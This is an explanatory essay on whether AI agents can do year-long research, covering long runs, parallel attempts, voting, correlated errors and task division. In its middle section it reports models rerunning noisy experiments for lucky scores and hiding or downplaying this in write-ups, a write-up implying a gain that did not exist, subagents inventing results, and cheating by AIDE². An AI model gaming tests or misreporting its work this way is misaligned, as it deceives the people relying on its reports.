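The two software benchmarks look worse here than they should because their budgets less than doubled, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. HealthBench scores did plateau, since a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

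A run counts as a success once it has produced a correct answer, whatever it does later, so these scores can't show whether long runs get worse. HealthBench has no single correct answer, so its score is that of the best answer so far. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks, and they fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer kept it. A model that can't recognize its best answer can therefore finish a long run with a worse answer than one it found earlier.

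Many runs also ended before using all their tokens. The software stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, even when the models had information showing their answers were wrong, about six in seven failed runs ended this way and one in seven ran out of tokens.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied this kind of repetition. They had models repeatedly improve their own answers to mathematics and game problems using three methods, one of which summarizes the work so far and starts again from the summary, much as an agent does after compaction. In 54% of runs, the model was stuck within four rounds on a set of answers that it rarely left, though sometimes it was stuck on the right answer, which is not a problem. Switching between two models reduced the share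 of stuck runs by 21 percentage points. The experiments used fairly small open models, so the strongest models may do better. Even so, a project that runs for an expert-year would probably benefit from an occasional change of model.

Some evidence suggests that newer models use long runs better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' tests levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they weren't.

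This evidence covers only a few days of human work. A day of RE-Bench work uses about 30 million tokens on average, which is also the largest budget in the table. The longest runs in the study, on a simulated 32-stage cyberattack, had a limit of 100 million tokens, or a little over three such days.

### Research without an answer key

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether a model could carry a research project from idea to result. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their results with a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

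On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying techniques it already had. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up implied that it did.

This task's numerical score should have made it easy to check, but scores vary randomly between training runs, and both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a lucky result. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An agent that can rerun a noisy test without limit will eventually pass with a bad answer, and over a year it would have many more chances.

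Later models had probably seen the human method during training but still didn't match it, so the difficulty evidently isn't only a lack of ideas. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several failed experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions with no numerical score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer it. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

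The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to those the human teams had started with, but they rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on weak experiments, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. It wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build wasn't possible.

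Five times, a subagent made a smaller mistake by inventing or misreporting a result, and the main agent caught it each time. AI reviewers also read the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted one in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers later did, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In terms of the formula, the check caught the error, but the agent couldn't repair it. The check may also have been less useful than it looks, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected these two papers too.

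More tokens probably wouldn't have helped. The two agents left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways. At the log-based price for Fable 5.2, $3,000 would pay for about a third of an expert-year.

Two papers are limited evidence. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The researchers acknowledge that some of them were publicly sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement before the study. Most importantly, the models date from before the autumn, and the researchers couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of work.

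Evidence from November points the same way, however. METR's new tasks included designing evaluations of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America reports that in another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result matters for proposals like Christiano's, in which much of the deliberation would be philosophy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

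### Where long runs have worked

AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so they can do original work. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a proof checker can examine each step as soon as the model has written it, so a false lemma wastes only the work that went into that lemma. The model still needs some judgement, since the checker doesn't assess whether a lemma is worth proving. But if the model chooses badly, it usually ends up with no proof, rather than one that might be wrong.

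A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much reasoning went into finding it. FrontierMath gives a rough idea of the cost of solving much smaller problems. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested solved the problem in 62.5% of runs on average. That many tokens would cost about $12 at Fable 5.2 prices and the RE-Bench mix of reading and writing. A research-level proof could cost thousands of times more, but we can't reliably extrapolate its cost from these figures.

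The longest run with a known human equivalent was in software development. Epoch AI estimates that the MirrorCode toolkit would take 2 to 17 weeks of human work, which is 4% to 34% of an expert-year. The job was close to ideal for a long run because the agent could compare its program's behaviour with the original's.

Optimization against a score has run for longer in wall-clock time. The company Weco ran its system AIDE² unsupervised for eight days to improve an automated experimenter. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that AIDE² kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. Hidden tests reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The run is evidence of steady progress over eight days, but not of accelerating progress, because nobody has shown that the improved system is better at finding the next improvement.

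Even the highest of these figures, 17 weeks for the MirrorCode toolkit, is only a third of an expert-year, and the low estimate for the same job is two weeks. The government's project included 15 expert-years of work that had to happen in order, which is between 44 and 375 times as long as the toolkit job. The $8,500 price is plausible for the project's proofs and well-tested code, because an agent can check that work every few minutes. Deciding which safety argument to believe is more like the work in the Kirgis study, where agents with a budget worth a third of an expert-year gave up on their best ideas on the first day.

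## When do many parallel chains do as well as one long chain?

On another run, the agents in the Kirgis study might have kept their best ideas or gone wrong somewhere else, so one option is to run many copies of the whole attempt at once and keep the best result. Ten copies use about as much compute as one chain ten times as long and finish in roughly a tenth of the time. Whether they do as well as the long chain depends on how likely each copy is to succeed and whether anyone can recognize a successful one.

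### How many attempts does a hard problem take?

Suppose every copy works on the same problem and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One copy fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all *k* copies fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A 95% chance of success requires (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. The table assumes each attempt takes one expert-year at the log-based price of $8,500.

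| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost | Chance of a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $250,000 | 65% |
| 1% | 299 | $2.5 million | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $25 million | 1% |
| One in a million | 3 million | $25 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

A chain ten times as long uses about as much compute as the ten attempts, so it has to beat the success rate in the last column. If a single attempt works 10% of the time, the long chain has to work more than 65% of the time, which is difficult. If a single attempt works one time in a million, the long chain only has to do better than one in 100,000, and almost any real progress would be enough. Parallel attempts therefore suit problems that the model already solves occasionally, whereas a long chain suits problems on which a short attempt is practically hopeless. The billion successive squarings described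 earlier are an extreme example of the second kind. A copy that stops halfway can only guess the answer, which has hundreds of digits, and no feasible number of guesses would help.

Nobody knows *p* for an unanswered question, so a planner might use the model's average success rate on similar questions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting an average into the formula overstates the chance of success. Suppose the model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all such questions and can never solve the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 299 attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, because every attempt on the impossible half fails. If all 299 attempts at one question fail, the odds are about 420 to 1 that it belongs to the impossible half, so there is little point in running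 299 more.

The difficulty of real problems varies more smoothly than that, which slows progress instead of stopping it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes a case where difficulty varies widely and the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of the number of attempts, n^(−α), rather than exponentially. If α is 0.3, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many attempts.

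### Finding the right answer among the attempts

One success among 299 attempts is worth nothing to a buyer who can't find it. A proof checker can find it in mathematics, and tests do fairly well for code. Most research has neither. Suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

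If p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 1% and the reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about half of the accepted answers are right. If p is one in a million, the same reviewer accepts about 10,000 wrong answers for every right one. The odds that an accepted answer is right depend only on p and the reviewer's error rates, so making more attempts doesn't improve them.

When nobody can check the answers, a common substitute is to take a vote among the attempts and choose the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 10% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. But if the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer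 more than 10% of the time, the right answer wins nearly every large vote.

Bay and Yearick studied 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised that to 45% by about 64 attempts, and further votes made little difference. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of the problems the model had produced the right answer but voting selected a wrong one. More than half of voting's successes came on problems where most attempts were wrong, but the wrong answers were split enough for the right answer to get the most votes.

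Voting among many attempts can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and compared a vote among 64 attempts with a single attempt. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because a few questions had very large gains. For someone with a single question, like the government, a higher average gives little assurance that voting will help.

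In Bahuguna's tests, a lopsided vote was a poor sign that the answer was right. On the questions where the first model's copies agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time. The second model did worse on the questions where its copies agreed most than on those where they agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this, and larger models may well behave better.

Another model could also overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the answers this step corrects separately from the ones it makes wrong. When none of the existing answers is right, only a method that writes a new answer can help, though it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

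### Why copies share mistakes

The formula for k attempts assumes that the copies are independent, which is nearly true for a fixed problem. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same model and found that its success rate on a given problem barely changed between them. However, the copies have the same success rate and the same most common wrong answer.

This sharing matters to anyone who treats each copy as a separate opinion. If *ρ* is the correlation between two copies' errors across many questions, *k* copies carry about as much information as

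k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large k becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes an entry in a mathematics contest for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3. They count as 2.6 votes, and a million attempts would count as 3.3.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured how much averaging reduces error on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging is most likely to help on such questions, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. If the answers had been unbiased and independent, averaging thirty of them would have cut the error by 74% to 79%, but the median reduction was 1.7%. A model that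 overestimates a quantity a hundredfold tends to do so in all thirty answers, so the average is just as wrong. The correlation between two answers from the same model was about 0.91, which means thirty answers were worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones.

Letting the copies debate one another didn't help. Three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged, so the consensus was no more accurate than before. Merging answers has a similar problem. In experiments by Rance and colleagues, one method repeatedly wrote new answers from random selections of the old ones. Within four rounds, 61% to 89% of its runs were stuck on a small set of answers, a higher share than for the methods that revised one answer at a time.

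#### Does it help to use different models?

Different models make only somewhat different mistakes. In the same estimation experiment, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat its best single model.

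Results are similar in other subjects. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models picking from a short list, at least one will often be right by luck.

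The contest entry also tried giving each copy of the model its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the answer. This is easier than finding different models, but it failed. The model's performance on a single attempt mattered most.

### Experiments with equal budgets

A fair comparison gives both designs the same number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) did this with five open models, using problems from two years of a mathematics contest and a set of hard science questions. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine separate solutions, and the final answer was chosen by vote. In the sequential version, it wrote one solution, then reviewed and revised it until it had used the same budget. Each solution or revision could use up to 4,096 tokens, so the total budgets ranged from about 12,000 to 37,000 tokens.

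Revising won in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest gap was on a mathematics contest, where one model scored 76.7% by revising and 30% by voting. The token limit probably explains some of this gap. A hard contest problem can easily take more than 4,096 tokens, so a parallel attempt may have stopped before it was finished, while a revision could continue from where the last one ended. The contest sets also have only 30 problems each. In a separate test of one model on the science questions, with budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, revising led by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points.

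Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used much larger budgets in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs, judge whether they were correct, and use the criticism to repair them. They tested it on 456 hard problems from programming competitions. The model had to choose its final program by its own judgment, and hidden tests then graded that program.

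| Design | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Repeated refinement | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated refinement | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel chains of refinement | 7.6 million | 61% |

Refinement used tokens more efficiently than parallel attempts at every budget tested, because each new program could fix a specific fault in the last. Its gains levelled off at about 500,000 tokens. Further gains required parallel chains, which presumably tried different approaches. The 16 chains used 7.6 million tokens in total, or about 475,000 each, so each ran for about as long as refinement kept helping.

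Using 16 times the tokens gained only six points, partly because the model judged its own work imperfectly. In a side experiment with eight parallel attempts and no refinement, at least one program was correct on about 54% of problems. The model picked a correct program on 43% of problems when it judged each program once and on 48% when it judged each one eight times, so the extra judging closed less than half of the gap.

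#### Results that favour parallel attempts

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues compared ways of using extra tokens on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, office-style workflows and command-line work. They gave five inexpensive models up to two or four times the token allowance of a single attempt. On programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the published example tests raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points, and no model failed a problem it had solved with one program. Revision hardly changed the results in mathematics or programming, but it substantially worsened them in workflows. One model completed 55 of 160 workflow tasks when it stopped every two steps to review its progress, compared with 78 when it worked without stopping.

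The same study shows how much depends on choosing well. When a model wrote three programs and then named the best one itself, the success rate on programming fell by 8.6 points compared with a single attempt. Most of the fall came from cases where the model failed to name a usable program at all. Yang and colleagues went back to the same sets of three programs and applied other rules:

| How the final program was chosen | Correct, out of 500 |
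|---|---|
| The model names one | 376 |
| The model names one, or the first usable program if it fails to | 437 |
| The program that passes the most example tests | 453 |

A correct program existed in 457 cases, and a few simple tests found one in nearly all of them. Running the tests took less compute than asking the model to choose. In mathematics there were no tests to run, and choosing by the model's judgment did about as well as voting, with 186 right answers from 292 sets compared with 182.

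These budgets were upper limits, and the designs didn't spend the same amounts. On mathematics, the DeepSeek model solved 52 of 60 problems with three attempts and a judge, and 48 by revising, but the first method cost nearly twice as much. Only two of the five models could take part in the revision tests. The study is better evidence about how to choose among answers than about parallel versus sequential work. It also found that a single attempt by a better model was cheaper and more accurate than the DeepSeek ensemble. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at 10 cents each, while the ensemble cost 18 cents per problem at peak prices.

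Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a single chain of thought, once it passed a certain length, did worse than parallel attempts with the same budget. Rance and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 60 attempts was right. When a single model refined its own answers, it didn't consistently solve more problems than 60 separate attempts did. When the refinement switched at random among three models, it solved 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the parallel attempts. Switching also made the runs more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a buyer would still need a way to recognize the right answer when it appeared.

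### Can these results reach an expert-year?

All of these budgets are far below the reference case of 21 million tokens per expert-year. Sharma and Chopra's largest budget was less than 0.2% of that, or about three and a half hours of talking. Zhang and colleagues' refinement chains levelled off at about 2.4% of the reference case, or 0.4% of the log-based figure of 125 million tokens. Their total of 7.6 million tokens is about a third of an expert-year, but it was spread over 16 chains, none of which had to keep track of a year's work.

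This makes it hard to extrapolate even the direction of the result. The sequential lead at a few thousand tokens may be due only to the parallel attempts being too short to finish. The levelling-off at 500,000 tokens may have occurred only because a contest problem that a good programmer can solve in an afternoon doesn't need more. On a question that takes a year, a single chain might keep improving for much longer, or it might get stuck early, since long runs have their own problems. Nobody seems to have compared one chain using a year's worth of tokens with many short chains using the same total on the same question.

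The arithmetic of attempts and votes applies to tasks of any length, but success rates from short tasks can't be used for long ones. A model's chance of solving a contest problem is very weak evidence of its chance of finishing a year-long project, which the government would need to know before choosing the number of copies.

### Cost, waiting time and mixed designs

The table compares ensembles with longer chains, assuming the log-based price and a speed of 100 tokens a second. It leaves out the cost of choosing among an ensemble's answers.

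| Design | Cost | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of one expert-year | $8,500 | 14 days |
| Ten chains of one expert-year | $85,000 | 14 days |
| One chain of ten expert-years | $85,000 | 145 days |
| Ten chains of ten expert-years | $850,000 | 145 days |

The ensemble takes longer than the table suggests, because chains vary in length and it finishes only when the longest one does. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 64 chains at a time on contest mathematics with a very small model. The chains used about 946,000 tokens in total, an average of 15,000 each, but the longest used about 32,000. Waiting for every chain therefore took about twice as long as waiting for an average one.

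The answer that eventually won the vote had typically taken the lead by the time the longest chain was 31% done. Zheng and colleagues stopped all the chains once the leading answer held steady, and dropped any chain whose answer kept differing from it. This cut the waiting time by 36% and the total tokens by 22% with no loss of accuracy. The method is sensible when a vote will decide the answer anyway, but it would be a bad rule for a research question where the one chain with a different answer might be right.

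Attempts can also run one after another until enough of their answers agree. With a slightly larger model, this used about half as many tokens as running all 64 at once but took 18 times as long.

A buyer with a reliable checker faces the same trade-off on a larger scale. If each attempt takes an expert-year and has a 1% chance of success, running 299 at once gives a 95% chance of at least one success, costs $2.5 million and takes two weeks. Running up to 299 one at a time and stopping at the first success takes 95 attempts on average, which cost about $810,000 but take nearly four years. Running up to twelve batches of 25, and stopping after the first batch that contains a success, gives the same 95% chance and takes at most 174 days, within the government's six months. On average, the search would end after about two months and cost around $910,000. This only works if each batch can be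 checked before the next one starts. If each check takes a month, the government is better off running everything at once.

Batches don't help with work that has to happen in order. For the government's 15 sequential expert-years, extra money can only buy more copies of the whole sequence. Ten copies in fast mode would cost $2.55 million, and the average copy would finish about two and a half weeks before the deadline. The slower ones might miss it, so the government would have to be ready to decide without them.

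Running ten copies of a model to find a proof is worthwhile if each has a fair chance of success, since only one proof has to pass the checker. But when the task is to judge which safety argument to believe, ten matching verdicts from copies of one model might be worth little more than one. The government would probably learn more by using three models from different companies and spending the money it saved on ways to test their answers.

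## Can research that takes years be divided among many copies?

Copies that all attempt the same question repeat much of one another's work. A human institute would give each researcher a different part of the question, and a thousand copies of a model could divide it the same way. The time this saves depends on which parts need results from others before they can start, and more hardware doesn't remove those dependencies.

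### A thousand person-years with a 25-year core

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, once described a toy model in which alignment research takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into pieces that one person can finish in five years, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them.

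Soares had human researchers in mind, for whom the job takes at least 25 years however many people join. He used the model to argue against research that brings powerful AI closer while also helping with alignment. If such AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years leaves too little time to finish the job, even if the world gets all 900 years of divisible work in exchange.

At 100 tokens a second, a machine would take 2.4 days to simulate an expert-year in the reference case, so each 25-year piece of the same structure would take about 60 days. A single chain would need 6.6 years for the whole job. Forty copies could finish it in about 60 days, which is 40 times as fast. Four copies would each take one long piece, and the other 36 would each do five short pieces in sequence. Adding more copies would save no time, because each long piece would still take about 60 days.

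This result depends mostly on the assumption that the four long pieces can run at the same time. Soares said only that none of them can take less than 25 years. The table shows what happens if some pieces have to wait for others.

| What has to wait | Expert-years in order | Time, speech | Time, logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all pieces start at once | 25 | 60 days | 362 days |
| The long pieces wait for the short ones | 30 | 72 days | 434 days |
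| Each long piece waits for the one before | 100 | 241 days | 4 years |
| Everything, in one chain | 1,000 | 6.6 years | 40 years |

The token count matters about as much as the structure. By the log-based count, even the work in the first row would miss the government's six-month deadline at this speed. At 750 tokens a second, the first row would take 48 days and the third would take 193 days, slightly more than six months.

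Wasted work hardly affects how long the research takes. Soares thought it more realistic that the divisible part would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years instead of 900, and it would cost about $150 million at the log-based price for Fable 5.2. The finishing date stays the same, because ten years is still less than the 25 needed for the part that can't be divided.

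It is less clear that 25 human years correspond to 25 expert-years of text. Soares's examples of slow work were general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thought each required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He also thought fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that a new generation then learns enough from the old one to understand the problem but is young enough to see it differently.

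Some of that delay comes from human careers, and a model could skip it. A new copy needs no schooling and can start from the latest notes. But it has the same parameters as the copy before it, so it may default to the same wrong concepts. Matching the effect of a new generation of researchers might require training a new model, and the token count doesn't include the compute for that training.

Readers of Soares's essay also doubted that so much of the work was serial. One pointed out that Einstein and Grothendieck owed a lot to collaborators. Another noted that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when governments put thousands of people on a problem. The reply was that engineers can work in parallel once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment research hasn't reached that stage. This seems fair for the theoretical parts. But much current alignment research consists of observing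 how models behave, which Soares considered among the easier kinds of work to divide.

### Broad problems and deep ones

Jermyn made a similar distinction in a follow-up to his proposal about the textbook from the year 4000. He now assumed a model that could predict plausible futures but couldn't be trusted to predict strange alternative histories. The simplest way to use it is to ask for the next five years of alignment research. A user could run many of these predictions at once, each on a different topic, and ask the imagined researchers what they wished they had worked on instead.

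Jermyn expected this to work well if alignment is broad, meaning it splits into many subproblems that people can solve separately. If alignment is deep, meaning it needs a long sequence of results, five-year predictions don't reach far enough. In Soares's toy model, such predictions would cover all 900 years of divisible work but none of the four long pieces.

Asking a model to predict further ahead raises the risk that it will produce a malign AI's output instead of a researcher's, so Jermyn looked for mild ways to delay AI in the imagined future. One was to tell the model that the United States had banned the export of AI chip designs, so that new factories would have to be built first. He thought this might delay AI by a few years, far short of 25.

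A person could also read the predictions and use them to write better questions. Jermyn considered that safe because the model never predicts itself. But this makes the work sequential again, because a person has to read the predictions between rounds. If reading and deciding took a month each time, six months would allow at most six rounds.

Nobody knows whether alignment is the kind of problem that can be divided among many copies. A planner may not find out until the work is well under way, because the results of the divisible research help show which parts depend on others.

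### Do researchers "stack"?

Soares also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher able to lead a programme started a new one instead of speeding up an existing one. He guessed that assistants and good support might double a leader's speed. He had tried and failed several times to get leading researchers to combine their efforts.

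In the most pessimistic version of his model, every programme succeeds after exactly 30 years, so starting more of them doesn't bring the first success any sooner. One reader replied that fixed times are unrealistic. Suppose instead that a programme takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding in any given year. The first of *n* programmes then succeeds after 30/*n* years on average. With ten separate programmes, the first success would take three years on average, the same as if ten people had divided the work of one programme perfectly.

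The truth is probably in between. If every programme needs at least ten years before it can succeed, and another 20 on average after that, the expected wait for the first success is

10 + 20/n years.

Ten programmes take 12 years and a hundred take 10.2, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. A model writing 100 tokens a second would take 25 days to simulate 10.2 expert-years by the speech-based count, or 148 days by the log-based count.

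Copies of one model would presumably agree on a programme more easily than Soares's researchers, so their work might stack better. But separate programmes are useful because they differ, and copies that share intuitions may all choose the same one.

### A tree of people with an hour each

Christiano's HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves, depends on a much more optimistic view of how far thinking can be divided. It can match years of thought only if almost all hard thinking can be broken into small pieces, an idea researchers call factored cognition. Part of the idea's appeal is that examples of what a person does in ten minutes are much easier to collect than examples of what a person does in ten years, and a model could learn to imitate the short ones.

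Suppose each person in the tree has an hour and asks ten sub-questions, and the tree has five levels. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

In a five-level tree where each copy works for one hour and can ask ten questions of copies at the next level, the copies together work 11,111 hours, or 5.6 expert-years. If every copy asks all ten questions at once, the answer arrives after five hours, because the longest path through the tree has one hour at each level. Each extra level multiplies the work by about ten and adds only one hour, so eight levels would do more than 5,500 expert-years of work in eight hours.

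The five-hour figure assumes that nobody needs one answer before asking the next question. HCH doesn't require that, and people rarely work that way. An engineer who learns that the wind loads are higher than expected will ask a different question about the steel. If *T* is the time a tree takes and people ask their questions in *r* rounds, each level adds one hour of the person's own time and *r* waits for the level below:

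T(levels) = 1 + r × T(levels − 1).

| How each person asks ten questions | Hours in order, five levels | Writing time for a model |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5 | 9 minutes |
| In two rounds of five | 31 | 54 minutes |
| One at a time | 11,111 | 13 days |

In the last row, the tree is no faster than one person thinking for 5.6 years. It is also at a disadvantage, because that person remembers everything she has learned, while each person in the tree starts with only the question she is given. HCH therefore saves time only where people can see in advance what they will need to know.

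### What happened when people tried it

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested factored cognition with human volunteers. In its year-end update, Ought (2018) described two sets of experiments, one with question trees and one in which people took turns working on the same document. Ought called both exploratory because its first aim was to learn how to run such tests.

Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report on the second set. Each player worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

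The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress but never solved it, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding the mistake required understanding most of the program, which took longer than a player's ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. She made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

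The relay is weak evidence about division of labour in general. Most players were new to it, their time was spread thinly over many problems, and Goldhaber and Evans made no controlled comparison with people working alone. The players also worked in short turns, one after another, rather than in parallel. This resembles an agent that has to summarize its history every few minutes, and the players had the same trouble with summaries.

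Ought (2020) then tested arguments structured as trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations, while a second expert added quotations for the other side. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never the whole review. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false.

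| Depth of the tree | What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 55% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 65% |
| 2 | Single steps with subclaims or quotations | 69% |

Always answering "false" would have scored 51% on these 49 trees. The improvement with depth is encouraging but fragile. The researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules lowered the accuracy at depth 2 to between 55% and 67%. They also said their results don't show whether depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

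The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations seemed to fit because they called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the characters were young adults, because one was a college graduate and there were other hints about their age. But the hints were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could show them all to the judge. Similarly, when research is divided among many copies, a flawed result may look sound to each copy that sees only part of it.

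EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, found a related problem in an early test of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When GPT-3 solved nested arithmetic expressions in separate steps, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it solved them in one go, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the work helped at every depth, but errors still added up, as they do in a long chain.

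### Wentworth's objection

In an essay he described as deliberately one-sided, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the experiments should not have been needed because ordinary companies already show how badly people divide intellectual work. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who knows the law would write alone, even though both are trying to help. The same happens with a product designer and a programmer. Companies would pay a great deal for a general solution, but none has appeared.

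A participant told Wentworth that progress in the relay mostly didn't accumulate, and that in the end someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. In one of the published examples, however, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth explained why his own projects were hard to divide. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the software, and sometimes a problem with a chip went away once someone realized that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could find these solutions by talking constantly, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not have, because no one would have understood enough to see that the problem was elsewhere.

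Wentworth's critics replied that copies of one person have advantages over a company. The copies share a goal, so they have no reason to compete for credit or budgets, and they could practise a way of working together until it suited them. One critic thought a group of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone. Wentworth largely agreed about small groups, and expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he did, but mainly because the team wouldn't use very many copies.

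He also thought large trees had their own danger. If someone far down the tree sends up a wrong but very persuasive answer, the people above may pass it on, and with enough people in the tree such answers become common. Good intentions don't prevent this, but frequent experiments or tests might, for the same reason they help a single long chain.

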